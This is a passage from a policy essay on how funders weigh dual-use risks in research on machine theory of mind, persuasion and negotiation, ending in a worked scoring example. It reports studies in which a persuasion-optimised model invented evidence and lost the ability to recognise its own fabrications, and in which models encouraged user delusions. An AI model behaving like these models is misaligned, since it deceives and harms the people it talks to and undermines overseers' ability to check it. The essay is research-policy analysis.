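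The negotiation project is harder to reconcile with the policy. According to the foundation's summary, the project will produce both a defence against models that deceive or coerce and better algorithms for cooperating in conversation. Developers could use a test that scores negotiation and deception to train models to be better at either. The summary doesn't describe a way to tell a bargain that benefits both sides from one that exploits the weaker side. The grant started in 2023, after the seminar but before the foundation published its preference for metrics that make this distinction.

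Of the five grants, only the Uppsala one funds research on dual use itself. The foundation notes that some of the skills behind coercion, such as making a commitment credible, are also essential to cooperation. The Uppsala grant is also by far the smallest, but that may be more because it was made on a track for early-career researchers, which limits grants to £100,000, than because the foundation considers the subject less important.

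Other grants on the lists are dual-use in less obvious ways. "Opponent shaping" means acting to steer how another learning agent learns. The foundation paid £10,000 for a project that would use this to avoid outcomes that are bad for everybody, but an agent could equally steer its opponent towards giving in. Two later grants have clearer safeguards. One, for £74,344, funds research on how models acquire goals such as spite, which concerns propensity. The other, for $213,707, funds a project to support negotiators in humanitarian crises, and the team will test its method with people who do that work. Few of the other summaries identify protective users in advance, as this one does.

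### The reply that others are building these skills anyway

Cooperative intelligence includes understanding others, communicating credibly and making commitments. A member of the foundation's staff, writing in a personal capacity in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Cooperative AI*, recalled thinking that this list sounded dangerous. The writer still thinks so, but argues that people outside the field are developing these skills anyway, and that cooperative AI should study them and promote their beneficial uses.

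The premise is well supported, since models became better at story tests and more persuasive through ordinary development, without the foundation's help. But one of the foundation's tests for a project is whether somebody would do the work anyway, so the reply justifies measuring social skills or making their use safer, not paying to improve them.

Cecilia Elena Tilli, who helps run the foundation's grants, takes a similar view in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a post from November 2025. She lists 27 properties that could affect how AI agents treat each other, including theory of mind, persuasiveness and the ability to recognise norms. She does not say which are desirable, since that depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use it. For skills with strong commercial backing, she suggests that the main question may now be how to reduce the risks rather than whether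 to allow the skill.

In the seminar, Clifton and Martin wanted to choose which skills to advance, whereas Tilli's question arises after someone else has already advanced them. Both approaches can be right, because companies have a strong reason to build persuasive agents and a weaker one to build agents that refuse to exploit a confused bidder. A funder can assume that companies will build the first kind and still choose to pay for the second.

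Tilli also proposes that researchers find out how one property affects outcomes, then measure how much of that property a given agent has, instead of staging whole dilemmas between agents. For the first step, she cites a 2024 study in which simulated agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted the same way. One of its authors leads the project on emergent norms. A finding like this helps people who want agents to cooperate, and it is hard to see how a fraudster could use it.

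### The $10 million fund of 2026

In June 2026 the foundation and three larger partners announced a fund for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. The partners are Google DeepMind, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Google's charitable arm is also a supporter. The fund offers up to $10 million, according to *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), about three times what the foundation had awarded by the end of 2024. Projects can receive up to $300,000, or up to $1 million if they are more ambitious.

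The fund covers four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as simulated markets
- the behaviour of large networks of agents, including dangerous abilities that appear only in the group
- the systems that establish an agent's identity, reputation and commitments
- ways of monitoring deployed agents and limiting the harm they do together

None of these directly funds better mental-state modelling. Work on identity and reputation looks especially safe by the standards used so far, because it can protect people without anyone guessing what they think. A simulated market is less clearly safe, since a company could train a ruthless buying agent in it.

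*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight selection criteria, none of which is a test for dual use. They include scientific quality, potential impact, cost and "philanthropic fit", meaning that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Judging philanthropic fit is close to judging what would happen without the project. The criterion closest to a test for misuse is whether the work would improve people's ability to understand, evaluate or control risks, but a project could do that and still give fraudsters a better tool.

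The list also allows considerations specific to each funder, so the foundation may apply its own policy to the projects it pays for. If it does, applicants can't see how much weight that policy will have.

Three of the administrative rules matter as much as the criteria. The fund does not accept letters of support. This saves applicants from collecting routine letters, but it also excludes a bank's written commitment to test a scam classifier, which would be some of the best evidence that protection will arrive early. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the applications, typically leaves ownership of the results with the researchers, so the funder has little control over what a team releases unless it adds conditions to the award. Schmidt Sciences also pays for long projects one year at a time and doesn't promise later payments. A funder worried about misuse could use that arrangement to stop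 a project after its first stage, although Schmidt Sciences presents it as a matter of flexibility and scientific progress.

The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced them on its blog as of 26 October, so for now only the criteria can be judged.

### Schmidt Sciences' separate agenda

Schmidt Sciences also runs its own programme. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out dozens of research questions for it without using the terms "theory of mind" or "dual-use", but the questions cover some of the same subjects. They include when models reinforce manipulative, misleading or approval-seeking patterns in long conversations with real users, and how to measure coerciveness between agents. Both questions concern harm that systems do, so answers would mostly help overseers.

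Several other parts of the agenda resemble criteria for ordering research by risk. Schmidt Sciences won't fund general capability tests that have no clear link to safety or to a decision. It also wants tests that stay valid when somebody optimises against them, because otherwise the score would become meaningless, as when a model learns to look honest. It doesn't mention that someone could optimise against a manipulation detector to manipulate better.

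The exclusions would also affect protective work. Schmidt Sciences won't fund product engineering aimed at immediate use, or safeguards that filter a model's inputs and outputs. The team with the scam-call classifier could probably get money to study how callers build trust, but not to put a warning on a pensioner's phone. The Cooperative AI Foundation would not be an obvious alternative, since it says it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results.

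Each rule makes sense on its own, because companies usually pay for products. But if every safety funder leaves products to the market, protective uses for the poorest customers are likely to be developed last, if at all, as with Picard and el Kaliouby's glasses.

### Military programmes in the United States

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded research on machine theory of mind since 2019, through programmes with quite different aims. In *ASIST* (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), it wanted agents that could infer their human teammates' goals and knowledge, predict their needs and offer help. The agents had to cope with surprises, such as a team losing contact with a key member. One award of $1.5 million, to the University of Central Florida, ran from October 2019 to December 2023.

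ASIST's aim is protective, like that of the carer who notices that someone has forgotten taking her tablets. Its published outcomes are harder to assess. According to 2021 slides on the National Academies website, a successful first year allowed a faster move to more complex teamwork. But the success they describe was in running the programme and integrating its parts, which doesn't show that the agents understood anybody. The slides also describe a plan to move from agents that only observe a team to agents that coach it.

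In February 2025, DARPA asked for the same kind of inference about enemies. Its 30-month Kallisti programme seeks an "algorithmic theory of mind" that models how an adversary sees its situation and weighs risks and rewards, and predicts how it will act (Keller 2025, *Wanted*). DARPA wants to use it to choose strategies for deterring adversaries or inducing them to act. Keller gives no budget but says DARPA expected to sign several contracts.

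The two programmes show why it is hard to tell from a skill's first users whether it is protective. The skill that lets ASIST's agents infer what a teammate doesn't know and tell him could also let Kallisti's models infer what an adversary doesn't know and exploit it. The second use isn't necessarily harmful, since a government that understands what its rival fears may avoid provoking a war by accident. But a charity trying to raise everyone's welfare and an agency trying to give one country an advantage can't use the same values of b and h in the formula for net value.

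DARPA's programme on influence campaigns had a defensive aim, but a system that tracks which stories spread among which people could help a government write its own propaganda as well as detect foreign propaganda. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the agency planned to spend $59.5 million over four years on the programme, Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS), in which researchers would write algorithms and collect tweets, memes, political advertisements and blog posts. That budget is about nineteen times the total the Cooperative AI Foundation had awarded by December 2024, so even a perfect policy at the charity would affect only a small part of the field.

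Another programme, Computational Cultural Understanding, began in 2021. It aims to help American personnel talk with people from other cultures by detecting emotions, social norms and signs that a conversation is going wrong. It is a norm-recognition project in the sense used earlier, with the same risk that somebody uses the detector to police speakers instead of advising them.

DARPA's most recent call, from September 2026, is closer to safety research. The agency invited companies to build a simulated market for testing how AI agents adapt, cooperate and deceive. It worries that AI systems will impair soldiers' judgement, for instance by encouraging delusions or leading them to drop correct decisions. Companies must test agents built on at least ten language models. The testbed must work on any system using only questions and the system's answers, so an overseer without access to a model's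 internals could use it.

Unlike the charities' criteria, DARPA's call requires the ready-made agents to run only inside the test environment during the first phase. This is a sensible rule for agents that might learn to deceive. DARPA then receives the software, including the source code, so it decides who else may use it.

In the same call, under the heading "dual use applications", DARPA explains why AI firms would want to buy the testbed. In American defence contracting, the term usually means that a product has both military and civilian customers, which counts in its favour. A researcher who applies to more than one of these funders may therefore call a project dual-use in one application and avoid the term in another.

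### The UK's choice to measure persuasion

The UK AI Security Institute took part in persuasion experiments itself, including the one that built a reward model for persuasion. That reward model would be hard to fund under the Cooperative AI Foundation's policy, because persuasion is clearly a dual-use skill. Testing the existing models with different prompts would be easier to justify.

The difference follows from the two organisations' jobs. A government may have to decide whether to restrict a model, which can justify building a persuader to measure the risk. A charity choosing between grants doesn't face that decision and can fund a less risky project instead.

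### Which criteria seem to decide anything

| Criterion | Who states it | Sign that it affects awards |
|---|---|---|
| Would it happen anyway? | Cooperative AI Foundation and the joint fund | The foundation says it is unlikely to fund commercially valuable work |
| Is the cost in proportion? | Cooperative AI Foundation and the joint fund | The foundation says it regularly rejects proposals for this reason |
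| Does it measure propensity as well as ability? | Cooperative AI Foundation | A separate priority area, and a grant on spite |
| Does it favour welfare over dual-use skills? | Cooperative AI Foundation | A grant on coercion, but no published rejection |
| Who controls the release? | DARPA | Agents that must stay in the test environment |

Questions about cost and what would happen without the grant seem to affect funding decisions most, probably because reviewers can answer them from a budget and some knowledge of the field. None of these funders asks applicants to estimate how soon a fraudster could use the result. The Cooperative AI Foundation comes closest by preferring less dual-use work, but it doesn't say when it would reject a proposal for being dual-use.

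A funder's awards alone can't show whether such a preference works. Suppose half of its grants concern dual-use social skills. If half of the applications did too, the policy may have changed nothing, but if nine-tenths did, the reviewers probably rejected many of them. Outsiders can't tell which happened without information about rejected proposals, and funders publish almost none.

The Cooperative AI Foundation says that its guidelines cover most of the reasons for rejection, but it doesn't publish how many proposals fail for each reason. It gives detailed feedback to the few applicants invited to write a full proposal, and expects to give none to those it rejects earlier. An applicant rejected at the first stage because of a risk of misuse may therefore never learn why, and could take the same plan to a funder that doesn't ask about misuse. The foundation does publish application numbers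 for its fellowships, and received 240 applications for 14 places (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026).

Four of the twelve grants on the 2024 list went to projects led by people whom the foundation also lists as advisers or affiliates, though some may have taken on those roles after the award. The foundation allows such applications and says that external reviewers play an important part in judging them. The rule is reasonable when few people work on a subject, but outsiders cannot check how it works in practice.

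A funder could publish how many proposals it rejected or changed because of possible misuse, with no names or details. Publishing rejected proposals in full would be unfair to applicants and could spread the dangerous ideas in some of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it has worked with some applicants to fund more modest versions of their plans. If any of those changes were meant to reduce misuse, a one-line description of each would help other funders.

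## A worked funding decision with five proposals

Suppose a small charity has £600,000 for research on machine social reasoning. Five teams have each asked for £300,000, so the charity can fund only two. The charity, the teams and all the guesses about months are invented, though published studies inform some of the guesses.

- **General training.** The team would train an open model on many kinds of theory-of-mind task and publish the weights.
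- **Manipulation dataset.** The team would label conversations for manipulation and for the weakness in the victim that the manipulator exploited, then publish everything.
- **Norm test.** The team would test whether an agent keeps to norms when doing so costs it something and nobody seems to be watching. One AI developer has promised in writing to run the test before its next release.
- **Absent-people method.** The team would train assistants to weigh harm to people outside the conversation, such as the landlord's tenant. The plan includes a model that predicts who would be harmed and who would object.
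- **Persuasion trial.** The team would measure how far models move people's opinions, then train a reward model on the results to see how much further they could go. A government testing body wants the findings.

### Answers to the seven questions

| Question | General training | Manipulation dataset | Norm test | Absent-people method | Persuasion trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen without it? | The next large models gain much of the skill | Prompted models already label nearly as well | Few tests vary whether anyone is watching | Companies have little reason to pay | Others train persuaders, mostly on simulated people |
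| Who can use it first? | Anyone who downloads the weights | Gangs with a programmer; no bank has signed up | The developer that promised to run it | Nobody has committed | The government body, or a gang if the reward model leaks |
| Training target for harm? | Partly | Yes, to choose drafts | Weakly, to look good when watched | Yes, with the sign reversed | Yes, directly |
| Propensity or ability? | Ability | Ability | Propensity | Propensity | Ability |
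| Does it track general capability? | Closely | Partly | Probably not closely | Noticing harm does; acting on it may not | Partly |
| Whose interests does it model? | The user's | The target's | Those of people the norm protects | Those of absent people | The persuader's |
| What must the team release? | Possibly no weights | Yes-or-no labels | Some of the scenarios | Tests, but no predictions about who objects | Findings, but no reward model |

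The norm test has the fewest worrying answers. The persuasion trial is harder to judge because a user is waiting for its results, but its output is also what a fraudster would most like to have. Adding up the good and bad answers wouldn't settle this, so the charity has to guess the size of each effect in months.

### Scoring the dataset and the persuasion trial

The charity uses the net-value formula, which multiplies protective months by b and subtracts harmful months multiplied by h. It fixed b at 2 and h at 5 before opening the applications. For each proposal, reviewers give a low, middle and high guess for the number of protective months and the number of harmful months.

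They guess that the dataset would bring protection one, three or six months sooner. The guesses are small because nobody is waiting to use the dataset, and a bank could prompt a current model instead.

The best evidence on the harmful months comes from a neighbouring subject, misinformation. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) sorted the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups and identified which tend to occur together. They then had GPT-4o write false claims with and without this playbook. Simulated readers rated the ordinary claims 2.68 out of 7 for believability and the best-informed playbook claims 2.94, a gain of 0.26 for the attacker. When the readers had also studied the playbook, they rated the playbook claims 0.32 below the ordinary ones.

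That sounds like a win for the defence, but it depends on how many readers get the briefing. If a share c of them does, publishing the playbook lowers average belief only when 0.32 × c exceeds 0.26 × (1 − c), which means c must be above about 45%. People also gained less than simulated readers. Among 749 American adults, the briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points, and its average effect on telling true claims from false ones was not statistically significant, though it did help with unfamiliar claims. Nobody tested the attacker's gain on people. The reviewers guess that the dataset would bring fraud forward by half a month, one and a half months or four months:

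- worst case: 2 × 1 − 5 × 4 = 2 − 20 = −18
- middle case: 2 × 3 − 5 × 1.5 = 6 − 7.5 = −1.5
- best case: 2 × 6 − 5 × 0.5 = 12 − 2.5 = +9.5

The worst case combines the least protection with the most harm, and the best case does the opposite.

The persuasion trial could bring protection forward by one, four or eight months, since the government body might restrict a dangerous model sooner. But the reward model would be a finished tool for choosing persuasive replies, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built. It might also make a persuader less honest. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play prosecutors in games based on historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another model played the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, they rewarded only a shift in the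 juror's belief towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, the prosecutor went from inventing about one piece of evidence per game to more than six within 100 training steps. It also got worse at recognising its own inventions, so a team couldn't check such a model by asking it whether it had lied.

The reviewers guess one, three or six harmful months:

- worst case: 2 × 1 − 5 × 6 = 2 − 30 = −28
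- middle case: 2 × 4 − 5 × 3 = 8 − 15 = −7
- best case: 2 × 8 − 5 × 1 = 16 − 5 = +11

### Which rankings hold and which reverse

| Proposal | Protective months | Harmful months | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm test | 3, 5, 8 | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | +1 | +7.5 | +15 |
| Absent-people method | 1, 3, 6 | 0.2, 1, 3 | −13 | +1 | +11 |
| Manipulation dataset | 1, 3, 6 | 0.5, 1.5, 4 | −18 | −1.5 | +9.5 |
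| Persuasion trial | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 3, 6 | −28 | −7 | +11 |
| General training | 1, 3, 12 | 1, 3, 12 | −58 | −9 | +19 |

The norm test ranks first in the worst and middle cases, and it is the only proposal that never scores below zero. It also stays first if the reviewers move any one guess to the end of its range and leave the others in the middle, with one exception. The exception is general training with twelve protective months and three harmful ones, which scores 24 − 15 = +9.

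That exception isn't very plausible. General training gives the same skill to whoever has the weights, so a project that gives overseers a year's head start is unlikely to give fraudsters only three months. If both sides gain the same number of months, the score falls by 3 for each month, so a more successful project does more damage. The best case's +19 is implausible for the same reason, since it assumes twelve months for overseers and one for fraudsters.

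Second place is much less secure. The absent-people method scores +1, and it falls below the dataset if its harmful months rise from 1 to just over 1.5, a difference of about two weeks. The persuasion trial overtakes it if the trial's harmful months are below 1.4 instead of 3. The guess of 3 depends mostly on how soon fraudsters would have a similar tool without the trial. They might have one soon, because Wei and colleagues have published their training code and Liu and colleagues have described another way to train persuaders. But both groups trained on simulated targets, and the trial would add a record of what moved real people. Three months seems a fair guess for fraudsters without such a record.

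With the middle guesses, the five proposals rank in the same order for any h above about 1.3, but fewer are worth funding as h rises. At h = 2, four score above zero and general training scores exactly zero. At h = 5 only two score above zero, and at h = 10 only the norm test does. Reviewers who disagree about how bad fraud is can therefore still agree on which proposal to fund first.

### Conditions that could change the scores

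The charity can go back to the four weaker teams and offer money on different terms, some of which would directly reduce the harmful months. The dataset team could publish only yes-or-no labels, share the vulnerability labels with researchers who apply, and let banks use its classifier through hosted access. The absent-people team could leave out the model that predicts who would object, because a company could use it to decide whom to overcharge.

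The persuasion team could test existing models with different prompts and leave the reward model for a second grant, if the first results show it is needed. Wei and colleagues suggest another option, training a more honest persuader. They got the best balance by telling the model which strategies were acceptable, training it briefly on clean examples and penalising misconduct. This would make the trial itself safer, but I wouldn't reduce the harmful months for it, because a fraudster who copies the training can leave out the penalty.

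Other terms mainly help the charity judge the work it has funded. The persuasion team should measure how often a model manipulates people without being told to, as well as how many opinions it changes, because Akbulut and colleagues found that one did not reliably predict the other. The general-training team should report its benchmark's capability correlation, and the charity should reduce both kinds of month if that correlation is high.

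A grant to change a model's propensity is less likely to fund something that scaling would bring anyway. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations in which users had become delusional and checked how current models replied. The tendency to encourage delusions did not reliably fall in larger, newer or reasoning models.

Finally, the dataset team should test its classifier on unpublished calls, ideally ones held by a bank, because a developer can train on any public test. The norm team should keep some scenarios private for the same reason.

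### How gates have worked in practice

Two releases from 2026 show how restricted access works. Guo and colleagues withheld the labelled claims, the briefings, the prompts that produced persuasive falsehoods, and the 2,000 false claims from their attack test. They consider each request for access based on the researcher's credentials, purpose and commitment to limiting misuse. They plan to publish the summary results, the 280 claims from their main experiments and the anonymised responses once a journal accepts the paper.

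The access restriction probably stops people who want ready-made prompts. It does much less to stop a competent programmer, because the paper reports how common each group of strategies is and which ones go together, and the attack prompts drew on the same patterns. The restriction also covers the briefing, which is the protective part. A teacher who wants to use the briefing has to apply for access or rebuild it from the paper, so the restriction reduces the protective months as well as the harmful ones.

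The *DelusionEval* team released conversation windows of up to 20 messages, which eight researchers had checked by hand for identifying details. It withheld the longer transcripts because it could not reliably anonymize them. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) allows only non-commercial research and forbids sharing the data or using it to improve systems meant to reinforce delusions. After a breach, Stanford can end access immediately, and the recipient must then delete any copies.

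That protected the 18 people who had shared their conversations, but it also means outsiders can't use the released data to reproduce what may be the most important result for anyone making a companion chatbot. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Other access controls are weaker. *Access the Hazardous Viewpoints Dataset* says that anyone who signs in and completes a form gets access automatically, with no review of the project. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of what people said they were thinking while they talked to a chatbot, has an open licence, and its dataset card merely declares manipulation out of scope.

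Tuteliq's *TUT-100* is a stricter model for handling an unpublished test set. It contains 158 synthetic conversations for testing software that detects child grooming. The company approves each request by hand, normally limits access to five named people for twelve months, and forbids training on the data. But it uses the set to compare its own detector with its rivals' detectors, and it may refuse a request without giving detailed reasons. The charity would do better to leave its test set with someone who has no product to compare.

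### Scoring the revised proposals

The charity lowers the harmful months for the four revised proposals, but not to zero, because restricted material leaks and published methods are easier to rebuild than they used to be. It also lowers some of the protective months. The dataset loses about two weeks in the middle case because researchers must wait for approval, and the persuasion trial loses a month because it would reveal less about what a determined attacker could do. General training becomes a hosted model that infers what a caller wants someone else to believe.

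| Proposal | Protective months | Harmful months | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm test (unchanged) | 3, 5, 8 | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | +1 | +7.5 | +15 |
| Absent-people method | 1, 3, 6 | 0.1, 0.4, 1 | −3 | +4 | +11.5 |
| Persuasion trial | 1, 3, 6 | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | −3 | +3.5 | +11 |
| Manipulation dataset | 1, 2.5, 5 | 0.2, 0.5, 1.5 | −5.5 | +2.5 | +9 |
| General training | 1, 2, 5 | 0.3, 1, 3 | −13 | −1 | +8.5 |

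The norm test still gets one grant, and three proposals now compete for the other. The absent-people method and the persuasion trial differ by half a point, or three days of harmful use. That is far smaller than any reviewer's uncertainty, so the charity needs some other reason to choose between them.

One reason could be what the teams will do if the charity turns them down. Suppose the persuasion team has a chance q of finding money elsewhere and carrying out its original plan, which scored −7. A grant for the revised trial would then also prevent that plan, so it would be worth 3.5 + 7q. At q = 0.5 that is 7, almost as much as the norm test. If the absent-people team would drop its project without the grant, the persuasion trial would rank second with q as low as 0.08.

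This reasoning is correct but dangerous as a policy, because teams would soon learn to put a reward model in the first draft so that the charity would pay them to take it out. I would count q only when there is evidence for it, such as another funder's written offer. Without such evidence, the charity could reasonably pick the persuasion trial, because the government body is waiting for the results and no company has agreed to use the absent-people method.

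### Signs that a judgement is going wrong

The most common warning sign is probably a benefit that nobody is ready to use. Even the revised dataset scores 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 if no bank installs a classifier trained on it. A sensible rule is to enter zero protective months until somebody outside the team has named a product and a date. The norm test would also lose its lead if the developer broke its promise and nobody else ran the test, because its score would fall from +7.5 to −2.5.

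An estimate of zero harm is just as suspicious, because any benefit at all then makes the project look worthwhile. Some research checklists make it easy to give that estimate. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) answers a standard checklist question about safeguards for releasing risky data or models by stating that the paper poses no such risks because it releases neither. That may be right for the paper, but the question doesn't cover a method that somebody else could copy. A paper can also give a vivid warning instead of an estimate. *DialToM* (2026), a theory-of-mind benchmark, warns that systems with this ability could exploit vulnerable groups, then offers the benchmark to the public on non-commercial terms as a tool for auditing models. The release may be justified, but a funder would still need to know how many months it gives people who would misuse such systems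 and how many it gives auditors.

The charity should also record every guess made before and after each discussion. If the estimate of harmful months for one proposal keeps falling without new evidence, the reviewers are probably adjusting their guesses to favor a project they like. The charity should look closely at scores that end up just above zero, as the absent-people method's did in the first round.

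A gate can also fail because nobody runs it. Someone has to read the requests for the vulnerability labels, check who is asking and withdraw access after a breach, and this work continues after the grant ends. If the budget doesn't cover it, the team will eventually approve everyone or stop answering. Approving everyone moves the harmful months back towards the original guess, and not answering removes the protective months.
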